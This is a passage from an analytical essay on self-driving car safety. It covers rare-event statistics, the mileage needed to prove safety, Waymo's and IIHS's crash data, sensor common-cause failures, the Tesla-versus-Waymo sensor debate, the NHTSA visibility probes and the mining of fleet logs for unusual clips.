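In the second world, about 990 kinds would appear exactly once among 1,000 events, so the estimate is 99%. In the first, the log would probably contain no kind seen only once, so the estimate would be zero or close to it. Both results agree with the table. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) explains that the formula needs no assumption about how common the different kinds are.

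Suppose a fleet records 500 unusual events in 5 million miles, and engineers sort them into 60 kinds, 40 of which appeared only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 40 ÷ 500, or 8%. Unusual events occur every 10,000 miles on average, so the fleet should meet a new kind about every 125,000 miles. It is easy to divide by the 60 kinds instead of the 500 events, which would wrongly give a chance of 67%.

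Seeing an event once may not be enough to train a network on it. A more general version of the formula estimates the chance that the next event belongs to a kind seen exactly r times so far:

(r + 1) × kinds seen exactly r + 1 times ÷ all events recorded

If eight of the 60 kinds appeared twice, the chance that the next event is of a kind seen only once before is 2 × 8 ÷ 500, or 3.2%. Together with the 8% chance of a new kind, this means the company has at most one example to learn from for about 11% of future unusual events. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this approach for machine learning by letting engineers set the minimum number of examples they think a model needs.

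The estimate holds only if the log is a random sample of the driving to come. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) states this assumption for training data. Engineers therefore can't use a log from San Francisco to estimate how often a car will meet something new in Miami. The result also depends on how they sort the events. If they count every bird dropping as a separate kind, the share of new kinds rises, although the road is no more dangerous. The formula doesn't measure severity either, so the new kinds may be mostly harmless.

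### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Even when a rare event has been recorded, it may have little effect on training. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity", meaning that the events that matter are so rare that most of the data contains little information about them.

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its internal numbers. The training software calculates an adjustment for each recording and averages these over a large batch. In Liu and Feng's simplified model, adjustments from routine recordings average out to zero, and only those from dangerous situations improve safety. But in any one batch, the routine adjustments do not cancel exactly, and the remainder can mask the useful ones.

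The usual measure of this noise is the variance. Let p be the share of recordings that show a dangerous situation. Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions,

variance with all recordings ≥ (1 ÷ p) × variance with only the dangerous ones counted

If one recording in a million is dangerous, the routine ones multiply the variance by at least a million. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of recordings, so the company would need at least a million times as many for an equally reliable correction.

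One assumption is that routine and dangerous recordings produce adjustments of similar size. Liu and Feng argue that this is most plausible early in training, when the network's numbers are still close to random. Once the network handles routine driving well, recordings of it should produce only small adjustments, so a factor of a million is probably too high later in training.

A network can be trained mainly on the dangerous recordings, but someone has to identify them first. The network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn which actions prevented a crash. Even a recording of a crash may consist mostly of ordinary driving before anything went wrong. This method also cannot cover an event that no car has encountered, because there are no recordings of it to select.

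### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

Instead of listing hazards, a company could drive until its crash record speaks for itself. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far it would have to drive. Their simplest case assumes a perfect record. If F is the highest acceptable failure rate per mile and C is the required confidence, the distance without a failure is

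miles = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A perfect record is unlikely over that distance, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when some failures occur. The figures below are for 95% confidence. Those in the last row also give the company an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

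| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, given a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it matches the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. Fleets are now much larger. At 4 million miles a week, the pace Stumpf gives for Waymo, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take about 53 years. The cars drive these miles on public roads with no human driver, so other road users bear the risk while companies gather the evidence.

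A car that is much better than human drivers needs fewer miles to prove it, but the calculation becomes less reliable. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, because about 99 people would die over that distance. But for a car that is 80% better than humans, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, which must be too low because even a perfect record requires 275 million.

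The death rate for human driving also changes. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that was as safe as human drivers in one decade could be less safe than they are in the next.

### What Waymo's 270 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco Bay, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The company compares their crashes with police records of human crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash in which another road user or object touched a moving or waiting Waymo, whoever was at fault. It assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human figure to account for them, but makes no such correction for serious injuries.

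| Type of crash | Fewer than the human benchmark | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death over 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The gap is too large for chance to explain, even with so few crashes. The company can be 95% confident that its true rate is below one such crash per 35 million miles, while the human benchmark is about one per 4.7 million.

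The crash total is evidence about rare events because it includes every crash they caused. A car that lost its camera images and ran off the road would count as a single-vehicle crash. Waymo reports 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, against a benchmark of 72. If the cars often braked suddenly for false obstacles, more drivers would run into the back of them. Front-to-rear crashes with injuries fell less than most other types, but there were still only 88, against a benchmark of 169.

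The record shows much less about events that are both very rare and very severe. A hazard that occurs once in a billion miles had only about a 24% chance of occurring in the total miles Waymo has driven. The company also says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, or one per 45 million miles. By a rough calculation, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes at that rate. The difference would be statistically significant if they had been in one, but not if they had been in two.

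In one rare event in January 2025, a human driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars at 98 miles an hour and killed someone in one of them, which then bumped an empty Waymo. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes this crash as a third of the evidence for a widely reported claim that Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The claim came from a report by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans. If it rests on three crashes, chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 times. That range is too wide to show whether Waymo's cars are more or less dangerous than professional drivers in New York.

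The record also covers a limited set of conditions. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo could not adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record spans many versions of the software, so it does not show how the latest one will behave.

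### Checking the record from outside

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, though sympathetic to Waymo, concedes that the results would be more credible if someone other than Waymo had done the analysis. In January, Zipper (2026) wrote in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know whether they are.

In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues at the safety group IIHS published an outside analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). *Where ADS Crashes Differ*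 (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage. Its results are consistent with the IIHS finding.

Together, these studies make it hard to argue that Waymo's advantage comes only from its own choice of method. But the IIHS study depends on Waymo's mileage figures and on judgements about brief, partly redacted descriptions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with about 8% of human crashes. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on wet roads, far too few to show how the cars handle storms. About half of the crashed Waymos were empty, so fewer people could be injured, but that does not explain why there were fewer crashes.

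Teoh and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply to new cities or other companies. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

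### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for dangers that arise when nothing in the car is broken, allows for scenarios that engineers have not thought of. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a bird flies past the car | Area 2: a dropping hides a cyclist from the camera |
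| Unknown | Area 4: an unimagined event that the car handles well | Area 3: an unimagined event that makes the car behave dangerously |

Engineers try to make areas 2 and 3 smaller. When someone discovers a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. Engineers can also remove scenarios by narrowing the operational design domain, for example by keeping the cars parked during thunderstorms. Driving 10 million miles would almost empty area 3 in Koopman's first world, but would leave 99,000 kinds of scenario there in his second.

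Hodge and colleagues explain that, under the standard, engineers verify that the car handles the known hazardous scenarios, then validate its behaviour in the unknown ones with methods such as randomised simulation. Nobody can deliberately test an unknown scenario, so validation means sampling widely and seeing how often something new goes wrong. The statistics are the same as for deaths. To be 95% confident that new hazards occur less than once in 10 million miles, a company must drive about 30 million miles without meeting one. Simulated miles are cheaper, but Koopman objects that simulations and test tracks only test things that someone has thought of. Randomly generated scenarios weaken this objection when they combine elements in unexpected ways, but engineers still have to supply the elements.

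ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not require area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, to be empty. According to Hodge and colleagues, PAS 8800, the newer document on artificial intelligence, requires artificial edge cases but leaves companies to decide how to produce them and how to measure the results.

Regulators who apply the international rules of June 2026 have to judge how much unknown risk is reasonable. Federal crash reports in the United States help only after something has gone wrong, and since June 2025 they have left out more minor incidents. This made the data easier to compare with police records but removed some early warnings of unfamiliar problems. Regulators could recover some of this information by asking companies how many new kinds of event their cars encounter per million miles, and whether that number is falling.

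### Listing effects instead of causes

One reply to the argument is that engineers do not need to name every cause. Lightning, lasers and fireworks can all turn a camera image white, and a bird, a leaf and a plastic bag can all block a lens. Sensor data can go wrong in far fewer ways than there are causes. An image can be too bright, too dark, blocked, blurred, late or missing, and lidar data can have extra or missing points. Engineers can test the car against each of these effects without knowing what might cause it.

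Some software testers already try abnormal inputs without having to work out how those inputs might arise in normal use. Koopman describes a method that mixes abnormal values with normal ones in the messages between a vehicle's components, while another program checks whether the vehicle breaks a safety rule. This kind of testing has found software that accepted out-of-date data or failed when its clock jumped backwards. In one case, a robot's arm whirled dangerously when testers sent it an infinite value for the angle of a joint.

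This approach works well for lightning, lasers and birds on cameras, which mainly affect the sensors. The list of effects is still longer than it looks, because engineers have to test each one at different severities and durations, and on different combinations of sensors. They also need to know something about causes to decide which combinations are likely, since a single storm can affect cameras and lidar together.

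The cause can also determine the right response. Waiting a few seconds may be enough if a bird blocks the camera, but not if a person does.

A list of sensor effects also omits situations in which every sensor works but the software misinterprets the scene, as it might with the construction worker holding a stop sign. Engineers can cover some of these cases by listing unsafe actions instead. Koopman recommends using a simple program to check for such actions, like the separate one that can overrule trajectories in Waymo's cars. The program would stop the car from driving into a pedestrian whom the perception software has detected, whatever the reason for the bad decision. Koopman regards perception as uniquely difficult to make safe because the program can't help if the pedestrian hasn't been detected.

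### A low total instead of a complete list

A second reply is that nobody needs a complete list, because human drivers have never had one and usually cope with things they have never seen before. On this view, only the total risk matters, and Waymo's record suggests that its total risk is low.

Koopman agrees with much of this. He writes that the question is whether companies can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, and that safety never required catching them all. He thinks companies are at least a decade from doing so, if they can do it at all. Waymo's injury-crash record in its current cities is better than that judgement suggests, but the uncertainty about deaths and new conditions gives his caution more support.

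A technology can also reduce overall harm while transferring risk from one group to another, as Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists, which shows no sign of such a transfer to these groups. In the smaller IIHS sample, the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but that figure comes from three crashes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times as high.

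Averages per mile are also a poor guide to events that affect many cars at once. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, damage roads and cut phone networks across a city within a minute. If such an earthquake happens once in 30 years, a fleet can drive hundreds of millions of trouble-free miles beforehand without producing any evidence of how its cars would cope. Having thousands of cars on the road at the same time does not provide thousands of independent tests of that event.

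Even so, a backup that protects against many kinds of hazard appears to reduce total risk more than trying to complete the list. In Koopman's second world, fixing 995 problems removed only 1% of the risk. A backup that made half of all hazards harmless would remove 50%, including half the risk from kinds that nobody has named. But the backup has to keep working when the hazard strikes, and a second sensor is little help if the same event disables both.

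## Different kinds of sensor, and when they fail together

A backup sensor helps only if it keeps working when the main one fails. Redundancy means having more than one part that can do a job, such as two forward-facing cameras. Diversity means that the parts work in different ways. Two identical cameras are redundant but not diverse, so a lightning flash that saturates one will probably saturate the other. When one cause disables several supposedly independent parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

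### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a car's camera is blind for one part in 10,000 of its driving time, and so is its lidar. If the two sensors fail independently, the share of time when both are blind is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

At their recent pace, Waymo's cars drive about 208 million miles a year, and they would cover about 2 of those miles with both sensors blind.

Now suppose that 1% of camera failures also take out the lidar. The share of time when both are blind becomes

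1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

This is a hundred times worse, or about 208 miles a year, although each sensor is as reliable as before.

More generally, let p be the share of time that each sensor is blind, and let β be the share of its failures that also disable the other. Then

share of time both are blind ≈ p² + β × p

Reliability engineers call β the beta factor. In this example, nearly all of the total comes from shared causes, so halving β would cut it almost in half, while making the lidar ten times as reliable against its own faults would cut it by less than 1%.

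A shared cause can make two sensors fail together more often even if it doesn't always disable both at once. Suppose both fail only in thick fog, which covers 1% of driving time, and each is blind for 1% of the time in fog. Each is then blind for 0.01% of all driving time. If they fail independently within the fog, both are blind for 1% × 1% × 1% of driving time, or one part in a million. An engineer who multiplied the sensors' average failure rates would get one part in 100 million, which is too low by a factor of 100.

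Faults inside the car can also make different sensors fail together. A camera and a lidar may share a power supply, a computer, a clock or a housing on the roof, and one faulty software update can corrupt the data from both.

### Lightning, a laser and a bird in two cars

The table compares a car that has only cameras with one that also has lidar and radar.

| Event | Camera-only car | Car with cameras, lidar and radar |
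|---|---|---|
| Lightning flash | Every camera may lose a few frames at once | Lidar and radar should keep working |
| Laser aimed at one camera | Cameras outside the beam keep working | Other cameras and radar keep working, and so does lidar unless the laser is close to its wavelength |
| Bird or dropping on one camera | Cameras with overlapping views keep working | Other cameras, lidar and radar keep working, but the car still needs a camera to read traffic lights |

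Other kinds of sensor help most during a lightning flash, because the flash can affect every camera. A laser or a bird usually affects only one, so a second camera with the same view may be enough.

The position of the sensors matters as well as their type. If a camera and a lidar sit side by side in one housing, a large bird could block both. Placing the backup sensor elsewhere on the car avoids this, though it gives that sensor a slightly different view.

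The mixed car is also less well protected in a storm than the table suggests. Rain and spray can degrade both the camera images and the lidar data for an hour, so the lidar may already be missing distant objects when a flash blinds the cameras. Radar would still detect a car ahead, but its resolution is low and it might miss a pedestrian beside a parked van. If lightning strikes the car and destroys its electronics, having three kinds of sensor may not help at all.

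### What blinds a camera and a lidar together

Cameras and lidar both depend on light, so they share some weaknesses. In 2023, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues set out to list them in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a systematic way of looking for things that could go wrong in a complex system.

The researchers followed the light from its source to the object and back to the sensor. At each stage they listed the properties that matter, such as intensity or reflectance, and combined them with guide words such as "more", "less" and "no". Experts then worked out what each combination would mean in practice. For example, "more" intensity at the light source means a light bright enough to saturate the sensor, and "no" reflectance means an object so black that it returns no signal.

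Five experts found 136 lidar hazards this way and linked each to an entry in an earlier list for stereo cameras. The total does not show how often the two sensors fail together, because the experts started from the camera list and some of the hazards affect only one sensor. For example, retroreflectors, which send light straight back to its source, can surround an object with false copies in the lidar data, but the list gives no equivalent problem for cameras.

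The team used A2D2, a public collection of Audi's driving recordings, to look for joint failures on real roads. Software searched about 41,000 camera frames for signs of trouble and picked out 3,455. People then checked the lidar data for each of those frames. The table leaves out 48 frames in which they found nothing wrong with the camera image.

| Problem in the camera image | Frames | Lidar unaffected | Lidar slightly or possibly degraded | Lidar strongly degraded |
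|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too bright | 2,690 | 92% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Particles, such as spray or fog | 623 | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| Too dark | 94 | 45% | 40% | 15% |

Overexposure rarely affected the lidar, although many of the overexposed areas were bright sky, where a lidar has nothing to measure. Particles affected it much more. Many of the frames with particles showed spray from cars on wet highways, and the lidar data lacked points for the water, the road and the other vehicles. This suggests that spray during a storm is more likely than lightning to make both the camera and the lidar fail.

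Across all three problems, the lidar was strongly degraded in 5.8% of the frames. That is well above the 1% in the earlier calculation, but it isn't an estimate of β. Degraded data can still be useful, and the frames, which all come from well-lit daytime scenes, are not a random sample of driving. Audi's team had also cleaned the lidar data before releasing it, which may have removed some errors.

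In a dark laboratory room, Zendel and colleagues placed objects about 2.5 metres from a low-cost automotive lidar. Lighting one object with infrared lamps more than four times as powerful as the lidar's own laser, at the same wavelength, had no noticeable effect. But when the lamps faced the lidar directly, it recorded 43% fewer points in the area around them. A lightning flash that lights up the street should therefore leave most of the lidar data intact, while a bolt directly in view might leave a gap. The lamps shone steadily, so they only approximate lightning.

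Transparent objects caused larger errors than black paint, which shifted the measured surface by about 2 centimetres, a distance that hardly matters to a car. A glass jug returned 23% of the normal number of points, and these were on average 1.7 metres too far away because many came from the wall behind. An empty acrylic stand returned only 5%, but the lidar measured the stand accurately once it held a sheet of paper.

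The laboratory tests did not measure whether a camera would have missed the same objects, so they show weaknesses in lidar rather than cases where lidar and cameras fail together. The study also left out radar, which is the better backup in spray because its waves are longer.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Early Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance software had a forward-facing radar. According to Hackaday's *Self-Driving Cars And The Fight Over The Necessity Of Lidar*, Tesla gave radar an equal role with the camera after a car failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. The company began removing radar in 2021 and said in 2022 that it would also drop its short-range ultrasonic sensors. Hackaday says crashes rose significantly after the 2021 change, but gives no figures.

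Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objected to lidar partly because of its cost. In 2019 he called lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*). Cost matters more to Tesla than to Waymo, because Tesla sells millions of cars to private buyers, while a robotaxi can earn back the price of its sensors by working all day. But lidar has become much cheaper, and the carmaker Rivian now puts its cost at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*).

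Musk also argues that conflicting readings confuse the software and create more risk than relying on one kind of sensor, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site. The article adds that Tesla built its own high-precision radar, fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, and then abandoned it on the grounds that it added more noise than useful information.

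A second sensor can indeed make a decision worse, depending on how the software weighs the readings. Hackaday imagines a camera network that puts the chance of an object ahead at 29%. Suppose radar returns an echo from 90% of real obstacles and gives a false echo 2% of the time when the road is clear. If there is an echo, the chance of a real object rises to

(0.29 × 0.9) ÷ (0.29 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.02) ≈ 95%

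If there is no echo, it falls to about 4%. The readings conflict, but the software can still combine them sensibly.

Near a metal bridge, however, radar might give false echoes half the time. An echo would then mean a 42% chance of a real obstacle, but software that still assumed a 2% false echo rate would put the chance at 95% and could brake for nothing. Musk's argument is strongest in cases like this, where a sensor's error rate changes with the surroundings and the software doesn't allow for it. But developers can measure how the error rate changes. Removing the radar would leave the car with the camera's 29% and no second reading to check it against.

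Another argument for cameras is that people drive with their eyes, so visible light must usually carry enough information for human-level driving. But a car's cameras and software may extract less of that information than eyes and a brain do. Human drivers crash in fog and glare, so copying human sight does not remove those dangers.

Tesla's most distinctive advantage is the amount of driving its cars can record. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a Tesla post saying that the company's global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day, roughly what Waymo's fleet drives in a year. In Koopman's imagined world of 100,000 rare hazards, Tesla's cars would need about 22 days to encounter 99% of them.

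The miles Tesla has recorded don't support its conclusion that its software can react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". Humans drive many of those miles, and a recording helps only if the company recognises it as unusual and trains on it. More recordings can teach the software to interpret a poor image better, but they can't restore detail that the camera never captured.

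### Waymo's case for mixed sensors

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made the opposing case in August 2026 at Startup School, run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. He accepted that humans drive with just their eyes, and called cameras a "very reasonable" choice for companies that want to match human drivers or build driver-assistance products. But he said that for a car that has to be far safer than a human, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early", according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*.

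The curve shows how safety improves as a company adds miles, data and training. Suppose missing sensor information causes one crash per 10 million miles. Better software can prevent other crashes, but it cannot bring the total below that rate. Dolgov also described reliability as a "ladder of nines", in which each step, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work as the one before. A flaw too rare to notice in a demonstration can therefore become the main obstacle to running a large driverless service.

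Dolgov said that Waymo's sensors do more than back each other up. The software processes the data from each kind of sensor separately before combining it, so it can compare independent measurements. In one of his examples, the lidar detected a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm when the camera images showed almost nothing. Objects can also block the lens, as the bird did, and TechRadar lists this among the weaknesses of camera-only systems.

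Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai has made the same argument. At a conference in 2025 he showed videos in which lidar picked up people about to step into the road before the cameras did. One was a woman preparing to walk round a stopped bus into the car's path. Mathews reports that the car stopped or steered clear each time. A year later Thirumalai told Axios that visibility had been far better with all three kinds of sensor than when Waymo removed one or more of them during training.

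These examples show that lidar sometimes detects people whom cameras miss. They don't show how often this prevents a crash, because Waymo chose the videos and the press accounts give no measurements to support Dolgov's curve. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show this either, because its cars also differ from Tesla's in their maps, backup hardware and the places where they drive.

The fairest test would compare the two companies' driverless crash rates on similar roads. Thirumalai said in 2025 that nobody could do this because the companies lacked comparable safety figures. The 10 million robotaxi miles that Tesla announced in December 2026 might be enough to start comparing ordinary crashes, but only if Tesla says how many of those miles were driven with a human supervisor.

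For now, Waymo has the stronger argument about rare events that affect every camera at once, because no amount of training data can keep the cameras from failing together. Tesla's approach could still be safe enough in good conditions, or if its cars reliably stop when their cameras fail.

### Grey kittens on grey tarmac

Every night, darkness also affects all of a car's cameras at once. On 3 October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 pm to 11 pm. Musk wrote that the main obstacle to running later was the risk of hitting pets that the cars struggle to detect after dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025.

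A grey kitten is hard to detect because light arrives in individual particles, called photons, at random moments. A part of the image that should receive N photons typically receives about √N more or fewer. If the kitten reflects 5% less light than the tarmac, the strength of the difference compared with this random variation is roughly

0.05 × N ÷ √N = 0.05 × √N

With 10,000 photons the result is 5 and the kitten stands out, but with 100 it is 0.5 and the kitten can't be distinguished from the noise. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves.

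Potter reports Musk's claim that ordinary cameras work well at night if the AI does "the photon count". This appears to mean that the neural network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings may preserve faint differences that ordinary processing would remove, but using them doesn't increase the amount of light the camera collects.

Lambert argues that lidar is the solution because it supplies its own light and measures shape instead of contrast. Lidar would probably help, but it would not make kittens easy to detect. A kitten 20 centimetres wide and 40 metres away spans less than 0.3 degrees, so a lidar that takes a measurement every 0.1 degrees would get about three points across it. Those points could equally come from a plastic bag, though the car would still have good reason to slow down.

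Closing at 11 pm narrows the operational design domain of Tesla's robotaxis, which is a sensible precaution if the software can't yet handle the dark. It also limits their experience of driving during the hours that are hardest for them.

### US investigations into Tesla's system in poor visibility

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 after identifying four crashes of privately owned Teslas in glare, fog or airborne dust. The cars were using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or its earlier beta version, so a human driver was responsible for watching the road. On 18 March 2026 the regulator moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

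NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect that poor conditions had impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact. NHTSA found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

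Tesla began working on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA opened its analysis, it did not know when Tesla had installed its warning update or in which cars. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more recent incidents. It notes that in April 2025 Tesla described photon counting as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare.

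On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with a reply due by 12 August. The agency asked how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and why Tesla had changed a degraded-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but NHTSA has not published the document.

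The investigation was still open in early December 2026. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars need radar. It alleges that the system fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver, a defect Tesla could conceivably fix with software. Nine crashes are also weak evidence of how often the problem occurs, because NHTSA has not published how far the cars drove in such conditions.

On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas. It cited the low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Braking for a nonexistent object is usually less dangerous than failing to brake for a real one, so designers of mixed-sensor cars can reasonably accept some false alarms to miss fewer obstacles.

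### When the car detects the hazard and misjudges it

In 2024, a Waymo car hit a utility pole at low speed while pulling over. According to Hackaday, the software responded wrongly to a "pole-like object" with no hard edge, such as a kerb, between it and the road. Another lidar would only have measured the same pole again. Waymo's cars have also driven into flooded roads after detecting the water.

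Better sensing does little to reduce total risk when most failures come from misjudging hazards that the car has already detected. Suppose a fleet encounters 100 million hazards, fails to detect one in a million, and misjudges one in 10,000 of those it detects. It will miss 100 hazards and misjudge about 10,000, so perfect sensors would prevent only about 1% of these failures.

Misjudgement also acts like a common-cause failure. If the planning software misinterprets a construction worker's stop sign, agreement between the camera, lidar and radar only increases the software's confidence in the wrong decision.

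More detailed sensor data can make it easier for a self-driving car to judge a situation. Hackaday notes that Waymo's lidar is precise enough to show which way a pedestrian is facing and to pick up a cyclist's hand signals. But the software still has to learn what those details mean, and developers have no recordings of many rare events to train it on.

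## Preparing for events the fleet has never met

A driving system can handle an unfamiliar event only if something in its training or programming also applies to that event. Developers can search their recordings for unusual moments to train on, or generate artificial recordings of events that no car has met. They can also add models already trained on text and pictures that contain a good deal of information about the world.

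### Searching recordings for unusual moments

A fleet records far more driving than anyone can watch, and most of it is routine. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of the self-driving company Motional for non-routine driving. They selected 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston.

Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs. Software cut them into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds each, or over 830 hours of driving. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts images as well as text, processed one front-camera frame per second of each clip. It was instructed to describe the scene, summarise what the car did, list anything unusual, and judge whether this had changed the car's behaviour. It then sorted each clip into categories, such as roadworks or animals on the road, and gave it a score.

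| Score | What happens in the clip | Share of the final collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Routine driving | None |
| 3–4 | Something unusual that does not affect the car | None |
| 5–6 | The car has to slow down, give way or steer round something | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | The car has to manage a higher risk, for example by braking hard | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | A collision is imminent or the hazard is extremely unusual | 0.4% |

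Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and accepted 82% of them. If every accepted clip went into the collection, the experts watched about 24,500 clips instead of 100,000. They also marked the moment when the car had to decide what to do, and each final clip covers the ten seconds before and after that moment.

This search would probably miss most lightning flashes. If a flash spoils 0.2 seconds of video, there is only a 20% chance that one of the sampled frames falls within it. A bird on a side camera would not appear, because Gemini received only the front view. The search is more likely to catch a dirty front lens, because the dirt stays in place for the whole clip and the instructions mention spray on the sensors as an example of poor visibility.

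The scoring also favours hazards that the car responded to. If the car passes an unusual object without reacting, the clip gets a low score. This is sensible when the object is harmless, but a clip of a car failing to detect a pedestrian during a flash would also score low, and developers would badly want that recording. The 82% acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the scoring misses such clips, because the experts never reviewed the low-scoring ones. Developers could look for them separately, for example by searching for moments when the lidar detected an object and the cameras did not.

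Each training clip also comes with written explanations. Some give the positions and movements of nearby objects, some explain the car's decision, and others rate the alternatives as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Gemini drafted the explanations of decisions after receiving the path the car went on to take. It was told to treat this path as correct, even if the images seemed to conflict with it, so its draft might justify any mistake the car had made. Two experts checked each draft in turn. Before corrections, the experts agreed with 85% of the explanations of decisions and 76% of the ratings of alternatives.

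A search like this makes good use of a fleet's recordings, but it can't find events the fleet has never met. Even in this collection, only about 80 clips scored 9 or 10.

### Generating a tornado or an elephant

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial sensor data for simulated driving. A world model learns to generate how a scene would look and develop. Waymo says most such simulators learn only from a company's own road recordings, which limits them to what its cars have experienced. Waymo instead started with Genie 3, a model from its sister company Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can generate things Waymo's cars have never recorded.

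Genie 3 was built to produce pictures, but Waymo's cars also use lidar, so Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar data in its own sensors' format. As the simulated car steers or brakes, the model generates what the cameras and lidar would record next.

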